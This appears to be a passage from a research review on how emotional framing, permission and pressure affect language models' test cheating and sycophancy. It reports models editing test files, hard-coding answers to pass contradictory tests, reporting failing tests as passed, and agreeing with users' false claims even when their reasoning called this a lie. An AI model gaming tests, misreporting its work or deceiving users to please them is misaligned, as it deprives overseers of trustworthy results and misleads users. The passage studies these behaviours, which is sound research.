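Shortcut wording rose from 0 replies with the calm message to 11 with the pressure message, and honest wording fell from 7 to 0. But the pressure message permitted the model to take a shortcut and the calm message asked for the truth, so an assistant that simply followed instructions would show the same difference. Only two other framings, threat and urgency, produced any shortcut wording, and both also directed the model towards the visible tests. Usman concludes that explicit permission was a stronger trigger than stress.

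The scoring adds to the problem because the program counted phrases that appear in the messages themselves, "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut" in the pressure message and "cannot" and "general case" in the calm one. A model that merely repeated the user's words would look dishonest after the pressure message and honest after the calm one.

The shame and approval messages are fairer tests of emotion because neither offers permission. Neither produced any shortcut wording, but the code results are less reassuring. No program can meet the requirements in general, so code that passed every hidden test most likely broke them, for example by using a loop. Code passed every hidden test once with the calm message and nine times with the approval message. An audience may have made the model more likely to break the rules. However, the calm message also reminded the model of the constraint, and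 there was no neutral follow-up, such as "please revise", for comparison.

Usman also looked for internal differences by averaging the activations at the last token of the replies for each framing and subtracting the calm average. The resulting directions for approval and urgency were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.957. Some similarity is expected, because subtracting the same calm average from two unrelated averages would give a cosine of about 0.5 if all three varied equally. The replies also stopped at 220 tokens, so the last token might end a finished answer in one framing and fall in the middle of a line of code in another.

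The size of the internal change didn't predict behaviour either. Urgency moved the activations furthest from calm and produced 3 replies with shortcut wording, while pressure moved them least and produced 11.

Steering had opposite effects in two models. On four questions that offered an honest option and a shortcut, adding the pressure direction to a larger Qwen model with 2 billion parameters raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%. Steering towards calm lowered it to 44.8%. In the smaller model, the pressure direction lowered the probability from 15.8% to 11.8%, and calm raised it to 27.2%. Four questions are too few to establish either pattern, but the pressure direction can't yet explain how the smaller model behaved in the main experiment.

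### Permission without emotion

Unemotional instructions can change cheating far more than any of these framings did. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of tasks when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but on only 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change lowered the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%.

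Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person also reduced cheating. On a harder set of tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Allowing repeated submissions, with plain feedback about failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, although more submissions also mean more chances to cheat. An experiment on emotional framing therefore has to hold permission, priorities and the number of attempts fixed.

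### A registered test of criticism and threats

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, came closer to doing this. They took their predictions from criminology, such as the theory that blocked goals and harsh treatment push people towards crime. They publicly registered the predictions for their coding experiment before running it.

The study used 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task was to write code that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a test required 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. The model was told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that its code would be accepted only if it passed every test. Editing the test file or writing code that passed the contradictory test counted as cheating.

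Five models attempted every task under three conditions: no pressure, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. Half of the 600 runs included a note warning that a human auditor would review every file change.

In the registered analysis, which combined the two kinds of pressure, pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76 and the auditor's note multiplied them by 0.60. Neither effect was statistically significant after the planned correction for testing several predictions (adjusted p = 0.093 for both). The registered analysis therefore doesn't support the claim that pressure makes models cheat.

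Two other registered predictions held. One was that models' statements about shortcuts would be a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.6 chose the honest option in all 200 written dilemmas about work but cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs. Asking a model about its values to look for a change of character may therefore reveal little about how it will act. The other prediction concerned excuses. In the dilemmas, answers that chose a shortcut contained an average of 3.23 kinds of excuse that criminologists have catalogued among offenders, such as denying responsibility, compared with 0.02 in honest answers.

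Ozer and Nti then analyzed the two kinds of pressure separately, which they hadn't registered in advance. Two of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated. Among the other three, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while under the shutdown threat it was 67%. Each figure comes from 120 runs, and chance alone would rarely produce a 19-point gap between the two kinds of pressure. But the researchers found this gap after seeing the data, and it comes from only three models.

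### Which account predicts the difference?

If a threat makes the Assistant desperate, and desperation leads to cheating, as it did when researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the shutdown threat should have raised cheating at least as much as the criticism did. The persona-shift account doesn't easily explain this result either. Science fiction is full of machines that scheme to avoid being switched off, so if emotional wording brings out characters from the training text, a shutdown threat should bring out a machine like that. A supporter could say that criticism suggests a harried employee who cuts corners, but that is an explanation after the fact.

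The information each prompt adds explains the difference better. Repeated criticism for failing the tests suggests that nobody will accept an honest solution and that the team cares most about the tests. A threat raises the stakes but gives less information about which of two conflicting instructions matters more. Peiris's account fits for a similar reason, since failed attempts reduce the remaining options and threats don't.

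A later experiment by Ozer and Nti supports this explanation. They added a sentence to the instructions saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models tested cheated in any of the 280 runs, half of which included repeated failure and criticism. Five of these models had cheated in the earlier experiment, in 88% of the matching runs. If criticism had increased cheating by making the character unscrupulous, one might expect some cheating to remain, although a clear rule can restrain an unscrupulous character too.

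Another reason the threat had no effect, according to Ozer and Nti, may be that models recognise it as a sign of a test, whereas criticism looks like ordinary work. They didn't check this in the coding runs. If they are right, the threat might have had two opposite effects that cancelled out.

Threats also had little effect outside coding. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play Wordle and two other puzzles, where they could cheat by finding a hidden solution file or exploiting a bug. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning and that it would be replaced if it lost hardly changed how often it cheated, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under higher stress. Making the puzzles harder increased cheating in most models, so difficulty again mattered more than the stakes. The small effect of threats matches the results on benchmark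 questions.

The written dilemmas in Ozer and Nti's study suggest how a model would behave if it shifted to a threatened character. Answering as themselves, seven models chose the shortcut once in 700 dilemmas. When told to assume human-like impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation, they chose it 64 times. In that role, DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and 65% under a shutdown threat. So a model can simulate a character that takes more shortcuts when threatened, but in the coding tasks a threat alone didn't produce this character. However, nearly all of the 64 shortcuts came from two models, and the role prompt named the impulses that would make a threat effective.

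Ozer and Nti also tested whether strain makes models generally more impulsive, as a change of character might. They asked the models to choose between small sums of money now and larger ones later. A story of repeated failure, criticism and frustration raised the discount rate, a measure of impatience, by a factor of 1.4. The effect disappeared when they excluded sets of answers in which a model had picked the same letter every time.

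A sentence explicitly telling the model that it was under pressure had a larger effect, especially after the model had already answered the questions. The sentence raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold as a follow-up. Ozer and Nti think the model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. Usman's framings were all follow-ups, so this could have exaggerated their effects as well.

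### A direction for "this task is going badly"

If failure affects cheating more than threats do, a model should represent how badly a task is going, and that representation should affect whether it cheats. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for such a representation in three open models. Each model wrote stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, with one version in which the task went well and another in which it went badly. The stories could not use emotional words or state outright how the task was going. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the stories that went well from those for the stories that went badly, and called the resulting direction task badness.

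Reports of failure raise the projection onto the direction even when the wording is unemotional. In the sentence "Your fix has now failed the test suite for the N time", the projection rose as N increased and levelled off at about ten failures. Changing the number of seconds the test run took had no comparable effect.

On an impossible coding task, the projection in Qwen3.6-27B rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the model cheated. It hardly rose in runs where the model didn't cheat. After the model tampered with the tests, the projection fell to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable task. But most of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs turned to cheating, so no particular level made cheating inevitable.

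Steering gives evidence that the direction contributes to cheating. Subtracting it lowered Qwen's cheating rate on one task from 97% to 39%. Subtracting a "desperate" direction at the same strength lowered the rate to 64%, and subtracting a random direction had no effect.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then split task badness into a mood part, which lies along 53 emotion directions, and a task part, which is the remainder. This is close to the test proposed earlier for the risky-code feature in Mythos Preview. Subtracting the mood part lowered cheating to 33%, while subtracting the task part at equal strength lowered it only to 70%.

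So emotion directions seem to be more than a poor substitute for the situation, at least in Qwen. Peiris could reply that 53 emotion directions together may capture much of the situation. The task part could also include material unrelated to the task, which would weaken its effect at any given strength.

With this moderate steering, Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other but kept submitting honest fixes for longer. The steering may have produced a more patient character or made the same character feel less discouraged. The experiment didn't measure persona, for example with the Assistant Axis, so it can't distinguish between the two. Stronger steering eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed, so it no longer had a reason to cheat.

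The results explain only part of ordinary cheating. The steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before a cheat. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in runs that ended in cheating, though subtracting it still reduced cheating. In Gemma 4 31B, steering changed cheating on a coding task but not on a business task whose instructions left it unclear whether the model was allowed to open a competitor's file. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think the state matters mainly when the model represents its action as breaking a rule.

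Nobody has measured task badness after a shutdown threat. If it hardly rises, that would help explain why criticism increased cheating and the threat didn't.

### Steering with emotion and with authorisation

*Emotion steering moves cheat* compares emotion directly with permission. It is an informal post about one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-written text. Its results deserve little weight until someone repeats them. The model had failed a coding task seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again, but it could fake a success.

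In the main version of the task, the model could cheat by changing a setting. Steering it towards "calm" and "confident" raised cheating from 26% to 44%, and steering it away from them lowered cheating to 4%. In another version, where the model could copy answers from a file, steering in either direction reduced cheating. The emotion directions therefore had no consistent effect on cheating, even within one model.

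The author made a second direction from stories in which an AI agent had or lacked authorisation for what it did, and removed any overlap with "calm". Steering towards authorisation increased cheating in most versions of the task, and steering away from it reduced cheating. In the version with the largest effect, the model cheated 20% of the time when steered away from authorisation, 65% without steering and 72% when steered towards it. The direction had no effect when cheating required adding a false record to a database.

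This fits the idea that permission causes much of what looks like an effect of emotion, but the measurements are unreliable. Another model judged whether each reply counted as cheating, and two such judges gave cheating rates of 80% and 33% for the same set of replies. Steering towards authorisation also shifted the replies' activations towards calm and confidence, so it didn't separate the effect of permission from that of mood.

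### Do default characters differ between companies?

After repeated failure, some companies' models express much more distress than others'. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer, usually with "No, that's not right." A Claude model rated the most negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10. One reply that scored 6 included the line "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." In conversations of eight turns, Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in over 20%, according to Platformer, and every model from outside Google in under 1%.

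The difference seems to come from post-training. Soligo and colleagues gave base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo the same partly written replies to continue. The base models expressed similar amounts of frustration, but post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. This is roughly what the persona selection model would predict if Google had selected a more anxious Assistant from a similar range of characters. The result would also fit a narrower explanation, that post-training happened to reward a habit of apologising.

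Cheating on impossible tasks also varied between companies. The table covers Ozer and Nti's main coding runs, including two models they added after the registered experiment.

| Model | Cheated, out of 120 runs | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 of 83 |
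| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 of 120 |

Kimi and Qwen cheated equally often, but Kimi usually admitted it. Frustration and cheating don't go together either, since an earlier Qwen model almost never expressed strong frustration. It is therefore too simple to call one of these Assistants "more emotional" or "less honest" than another. One sentence about priorities stopped the five models that had cheated, so much of the difference lies in how each model interprets an unclear instruction. This is a narrower difference than willingness to break rules, but how someone acts when the rules are unclear is a large part of what we usually mean by character.

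The result of an emotional framing experiment on one company's model may not hold for another's. Gemini's rate was already 100%, so criticism couldn't raise it, and Claude's stayed at zero throughout.

Soligo and colleagues also tested what makes Gemma's frustration build up. Frustration stayed low when the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answers, so working on an impossible puzzle for several turns wasn't enough to cause it. When the user kept rejecting answers but the model couldn't see its own earlier replies, about 14% of replies reached high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when it could see them. The earlier replies may act as evidence about the Assistant's character, since an Assistant that has already despaired three times is probably the sort of character who despairs. But a lasting mood, or the model simply copying its earlier replies,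 would produce the same pattern.

After Gemma was trained on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to these puzzles to prefer the calm ones, high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests. Internal measurements suggested that the model's represented emotions had weakened too. Scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks didn't change, but those benchmarks involve no repeated rejection, so they can't show whether frustration makes the model's work worse.

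The calmer version of Gemma would be useful for testing why criticism increases cheating. Researchers could give both versions the same impossible coding tasks and the same criticism. If the calmer one cheats less, the Assistant's mood or character is probably part of the reason. If both cheat equally often, the information about the task in the criticism may be enough to explain the increase.

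## Flattery, encouragement and pressure to agree

Users who don't criticise a model often try kindness instead, such as praise ("you're brilliant at this, you never get it wrong") or encouragement ("don't give up, you're nearly there"). Other emotional messages press the model to accept a claim, as in "I've been so worried, please just tell me ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril."

If emotional framing shifts the persona a model simulates, then flattery, encouragement and pressure to agree should have different effects. Praise should make the model simulate the sort of person who receives such praise, probably a confident expert, so its answers should become more confident and perhaps more accurate. Encouragement should make it simulate a persistent colleague, who makes more attempts before giving up but may do no better on a question that takes one attempt. Emotional pressure to accept a claim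 should make it simulate someone eager to please, who gives in even when they know the claim is wrong.

### Praise

Few studies have tested praise directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's benchmark scores fell sharply after flattery, but most of the drop disappeared when the model had to reason first. Praise may therefore affect how much work a model does more than it affects the model's knowledge.

*Does it matter if you're polite to Claude?*, a blog post about 500 calls to two Claude models, hints at the same thing. The models received five coding and research tasks in seven tones, and every answer was correct. One task asked for a plan, then code, then tests. With a neutral prompt, the ratio of plan length to code length in Opus 4.7's replies was 0.60. It fell to 0.42 with a prompt that described the model as the best at this and included the sentence "I trust your judgment completely". In Sonnet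 4.5, flattery hardly changed the ratio, but hostility lowered it from 0.78 to 0.55.

If the author spread the calls evenly, each ratio comes from about seven replies, so these numbers are useful only for deciding what to test. The tasks were also too easy to show whether a shorter plan is harmful. A better experiment would use problems on which skipping the plan causes mistakes, and would test praise and trust separately. "I trust your judgment completely" suggests that the user doesn't need to see the plan, so a model could shorten it without simulating a different persona. If praise alone shortened the plans, and also made the model hedge less on unrelated questions, it would be more plausible that the model was simulating a confident expert.

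### Encouragement

Patel and Liang compared encouragement with joy, anger and insecurity. They started with 17 emotional sentences written by people and had GPT-4o mini generate 415 more, at intensities from 1 to 10. The encouraging sentences told the model it had a good chance of solving the problem, while the insecure ones included doubts that it would manage. They then added the sentences to prompts for GPT-4o mini.

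The accuracy questions could include a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen, so they partly tested whether the model would follow it. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with encouragement written by people, the largest change for any emotion. It changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point with anger or insecurity. But accuracy without any emotional sentence ranged from 89% to 93% across the experiment, so a gain of 2 points could easily be chance, and Patel and Liang ran no significance tests.

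In the sycophancy test, the model gave feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems, with and without an emotional sentence in the prompt. GPT-4o mini then judged which reply was more positive. In the table, 0.5 means no difference, and a higher number means the reply to the emotional prompt was more often judged the more positive one. The first number in each cell is for emotional sentences written by people, and the second is for those written by GPT-4o mini.

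| Emotion | Arguments | Maths | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.61 |
| Joy | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.60 |
| Anger | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.50 |
| Insecurity | 0.37 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.27 | 0.43 / 0.22 |

Patel and Liang conclude that positive emotions increase sycophancy and negative ones barely affect it, but their scores don't fit this well. Encouragement written by people made feedback on poems less positive, and insecurity caused the largest shifts, making feedback much less positive. The model may have matched the mood of the prompt. A more positive reply also isn't necessarily less honest, since some poems deserve praise.

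Toxicity scores fell by less than 2% of their original value with all four emotions. According to the paper, GPT-4o mini rated the prompts with and without the added sentence, so the scores may have fallen only because a harmless sentence diluted an offensive text. The main results also combine all the intensities, so they can't show whether stronger wording has stronger effects.

In an older experiment, reported in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared six encouraging sentences with six provocative ones ("Show me the right answer") and six critical ones ("I'll be angry if you make more mistakes"). On nine hard reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 56.6% to 60.0% with encouragement, 58.4% with provocation and 58.5% with criticism.

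Much of this came from one task, keeping track of seven objects, on which all three kinds of sentence raised the score by 13 to 21 points. Without that task, encouragement still raised the average by about 2 points, while provocation and criticism changed it by less than one. In Llama 2, provocation did slightly better than encouragement. Chen and colleagues also report that encouragement raised the model's rating of its own abilities and criticism lowered it, even though criticism didn't lower average accuracy.

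Neither experiment measured persistence, and the evidence that encouragement makes models try harder is mostly anecdotal. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Platformer that coding agents often fail because they give up or don't try hard enough, and that in his experience Claude models work harder when he encourages them, though he said users should still point out mistakes. The same article describes a user whose Gemini model deleted all its code and told him to try another chatbot. After he wrote that it had done well so far, it finished the job, though it might also have done so if he had written "please continue".

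To test whether encouragement makes an agent persist longer, researchers could give it long tasks that it solves about half the time, answer each failed attempt with either encouragement or "please continue", and count the attempts before it gives up. The coding experiments can't replace this test because their encouraging message also told the model that honesty was the right move.

### The same push with thirteen openings

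Researchers have studied pressure to agree much more carefully. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, gave 200 questions to eight models with their reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, the user sent three messages with fixed wording that pushed a wrong answer or, if the question had no agreed answer, one side of it. One condition used these messages alone. The other twelve added a sentence to the start of each message. In eight of them the sentence was a fallacy, such as a claim that everyone agrees, and in four it expressed an emotion, such as "I feel hopeless about this."

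The emotional sentences made models yield less often than plain repetition did. By the last message, models had adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 13.2% with emotional sentences and 12.9% with fallacies. When Yang and colleagues compared the same model on the same question, emotional sentences lowered the rate by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.6). Constant despair had almost no effect (14.9%), and a shift from joy to despair lowered the rate most (11.6%).

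The type of question mattered far more. The models abandoned easily checked facts in 1.3% of conversations, but endorsed the user's preferred personal choice, such as a warm bath instead of a slow walk, in 77.0%.

The emotional sentences were short and mild, and the plain pushes also expressed some feeling, since the last one began "Please, just tell me plainly". The experiment therefore shows that a brief statement of feeling adds nothing to a plea. A long, distressed conversation might still have an effect.

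The user's emotion changed some answers, but not in the direction one would expect from a model that tries to please. When the user was joyful about a personal choice, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed it in 85% of conversations. One message later, when the user had become worried, it endorsed the choice in only 30%. When the user had felt hopeless throughout, it endorsed the choice in 72% at the same point. The change of mood may have served as information, since someone who was happy with a plan and is now worried about it may need a different one.

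### Longer arguments and rash decisions

Emotional appeals look more powerful in *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), where a language model played a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. On questions containing a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had accepted the assumption in 25% of conversations after five turns and 65% after 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 51% to 97%. These figures include a few questions on which the models did not give the correct position at the start. The tested model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional messages, compared with 20.0% to 25.6% of messages that used faulty logic, claimed credibility or simply disagreed.

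However, the simulated user chose its own tactics. If it used emotional messages mainly when the model was already likely to concede, more concessions would follow those messages even if the messages didn't cause them. Assigning the tactic at random on each turn would remove this problem.

Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, controlled when the emotion appeared. Simulated users had decided to do something rash, such as leaving a job to write full time with 500 followers and six months' savings. In one version, the user gave the facts over several messages without emotion. In another, the user gave the same facts over the same number of messages but also expressed burnout and desperation. On a scale from 0 to 100, six models' average endorsement of the plan was 18.6 without the emotion and 31.5 with it. The increase was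 statistically significant in five of the six. The sixth, Claude Opus 4.8, went from 10.1 to 6.9, a change small enough to be due to chance.

This is the best evidence that distress makes models more agreeable, but it has two weaknesses. The distressed user said "I can only breathe when I write", which expresses a feeling but is also a reason to write more. The score also mixes warmth with advice. It adds up eight items rated from 0 to 4, four of which are encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone. One extra point on each of these would raise the score by 12.5, almost the whole effect, even if the warnings about money and risk stayed the same. Reporting the warnings separately would show whether the models gave worse advice or the same advice more kindly.

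### What one phrasing can show

Many comparisons of this kind depend on a few sentences that the researchers happened to write. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) measured how much the choice of sentence matters. They selected factual questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. They then contradicted the model in a single message and checked whether it collapsed, meaning it adopted a particular wrong answer. They used a reference script and 12 other templates, six written by each of two researchers, who worked independently and before seeing any replies.

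The table shows how each small model's collapse rate with the templates differed from its rate with the reference script, in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | Average of 12 templates | Range across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 36 | −13.2 | −22.2 to +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | −22.3 | −35.1 to −8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 23 | −29.0 | −43.5 to −4.3 |

The reference script was unusually effective in all three models, so testing it alone would have overstated the collapse rate for a typical template by 13 to 29 points. In Qwen, the weakest template caused eight fewer collapses than the reference script over 36 questions, and the strongest caused three more.

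This is a serious problem for studies of emotional framing. Suppose a researcher writes one neutral message and one emotional message, and Qwen collapses 10 points more often with the emotional one. The templates' effects in Qwen had a standard deviation of about 10 points, so any two of them would typically differ by about 11. The researcher therefore couldn't tell whether emotion caused the difference.

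To find out, they would need many messages of each kind and would need to treat each message as one observation. Even with 12 neutral and 12 emotional messages, a difference of less than about 8 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Yang and colleagues partly did this by writing three versions of most of their added sentences.

Rankings of different kinds of pressure are unreliable for the same reason. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that models that accept images were swayed more by a bare statement of the wrong answer than by appeals to authority or social consensus. But the order of the weaker kinds of pressure changed when the researchers paraphrased the messages.

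### A people-pleaser or something simpler

A model may accept a user's answer because the user sounds sure and the model has no reliable answer of its own. This requires no change of character, since a sensible person also defers to someone who seems to know. Yang and colleagues' results on their hardest logic puzzles support this explanation. Models adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% about puzzles they could solve reliably. Two of the models never adopted a wrong answer on any puzzle or set of equations when they used maximum reasoning. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) similarly reports that models change their answer to match the user's more often when their original answer was wrong, although they abandon some correct answers too.

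However, reading confidence as evidence can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models when they gave in. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and had drafted a plan to correct the claim, which it didn't follow in its answer.

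Dutta and colleagues found another problem with this explanation. They gave three small models a false correction and a verified passage that contradicted it. The models had previously answered these questions correctly, but now gave the right answer in only 22 of 115 cases. A model that was weighing evidence should have relied on the passage.

The other simple explanation is that training rewards agreement. Developers tune models partly on people's ratings, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people favour replies that agree with them. If this is the cause, models should resist best where training also penalises agreement, and they seem to. Developers train models specifically not to endorse stereotypes, and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted stereotypes in only 20% of Tang and colleagues' conversations, compared with 65% for false assumptions. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports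 that training with a new reward reduced one common form of sycophancy, in which the user suggests an answer in advance, by 15 to 17 points in five models.

Neither result proves that training created the tendency. Tang and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing Olmo 3 before and after post-training. On the stereotype questions, the base model gave in 8% of the time, compared with 44% and 62% for the two post-trained versions. But the base model often got stuck repeating one reply, which counted as not giving in.

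The training explanation is also compatible with the model simulating a persona. According to the persona selection model, rewarding agreement is one way to produce an Assistant who is eager to please. But that Assistant would be eager to please in calm conversations too. The persona-shift account requires emotional wording to make the Assistant more eager to please, and emotional wording did not have that effect in the best controlled of these experiments, by Yang and colleagues.

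There is also some evidence against a single people-pleasing trait. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that agreeing with a user's false claim and lavishly praising the user are separate behaviours in the model, whereas a people-pleaser would probably do both. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, the new reward improved resistance to most forms of implied pressure but not to a user's emotional investment in an opinion. The researchers think this is because the training had targeted appeals to authority. If the training had made the character less eager to please, resistance to emotional pressure should have improved too.

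A people-pleasing persona remains most plausible when distressed users ask for advice, because there is often no fact to check and Shin and colleagues found a sizeable effect. But the Assistant could still be the same character in a more affectionate mood, since steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the "loving" vector increased sycophancy. Researchers could test for a people-pleasing persona by having a distressed user discuss leaving a job and then ask for feedback on a weak essay by someone else. If the model is simulating a people-pleaser, its feedback should be more lenient than after a calm version of the same conversation. If training has only taught it to comfort people about their troubles, its feedback shouldn't change.
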